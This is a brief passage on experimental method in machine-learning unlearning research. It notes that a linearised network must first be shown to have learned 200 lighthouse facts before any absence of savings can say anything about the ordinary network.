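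Researchers must also check that the linearised network learned the facts before they test unlearning. If fixed features can't support 200 new facts about lighthouses, there will be nothing to unlearn, and they can't infer anything about the ordinary network from the absence of savings.
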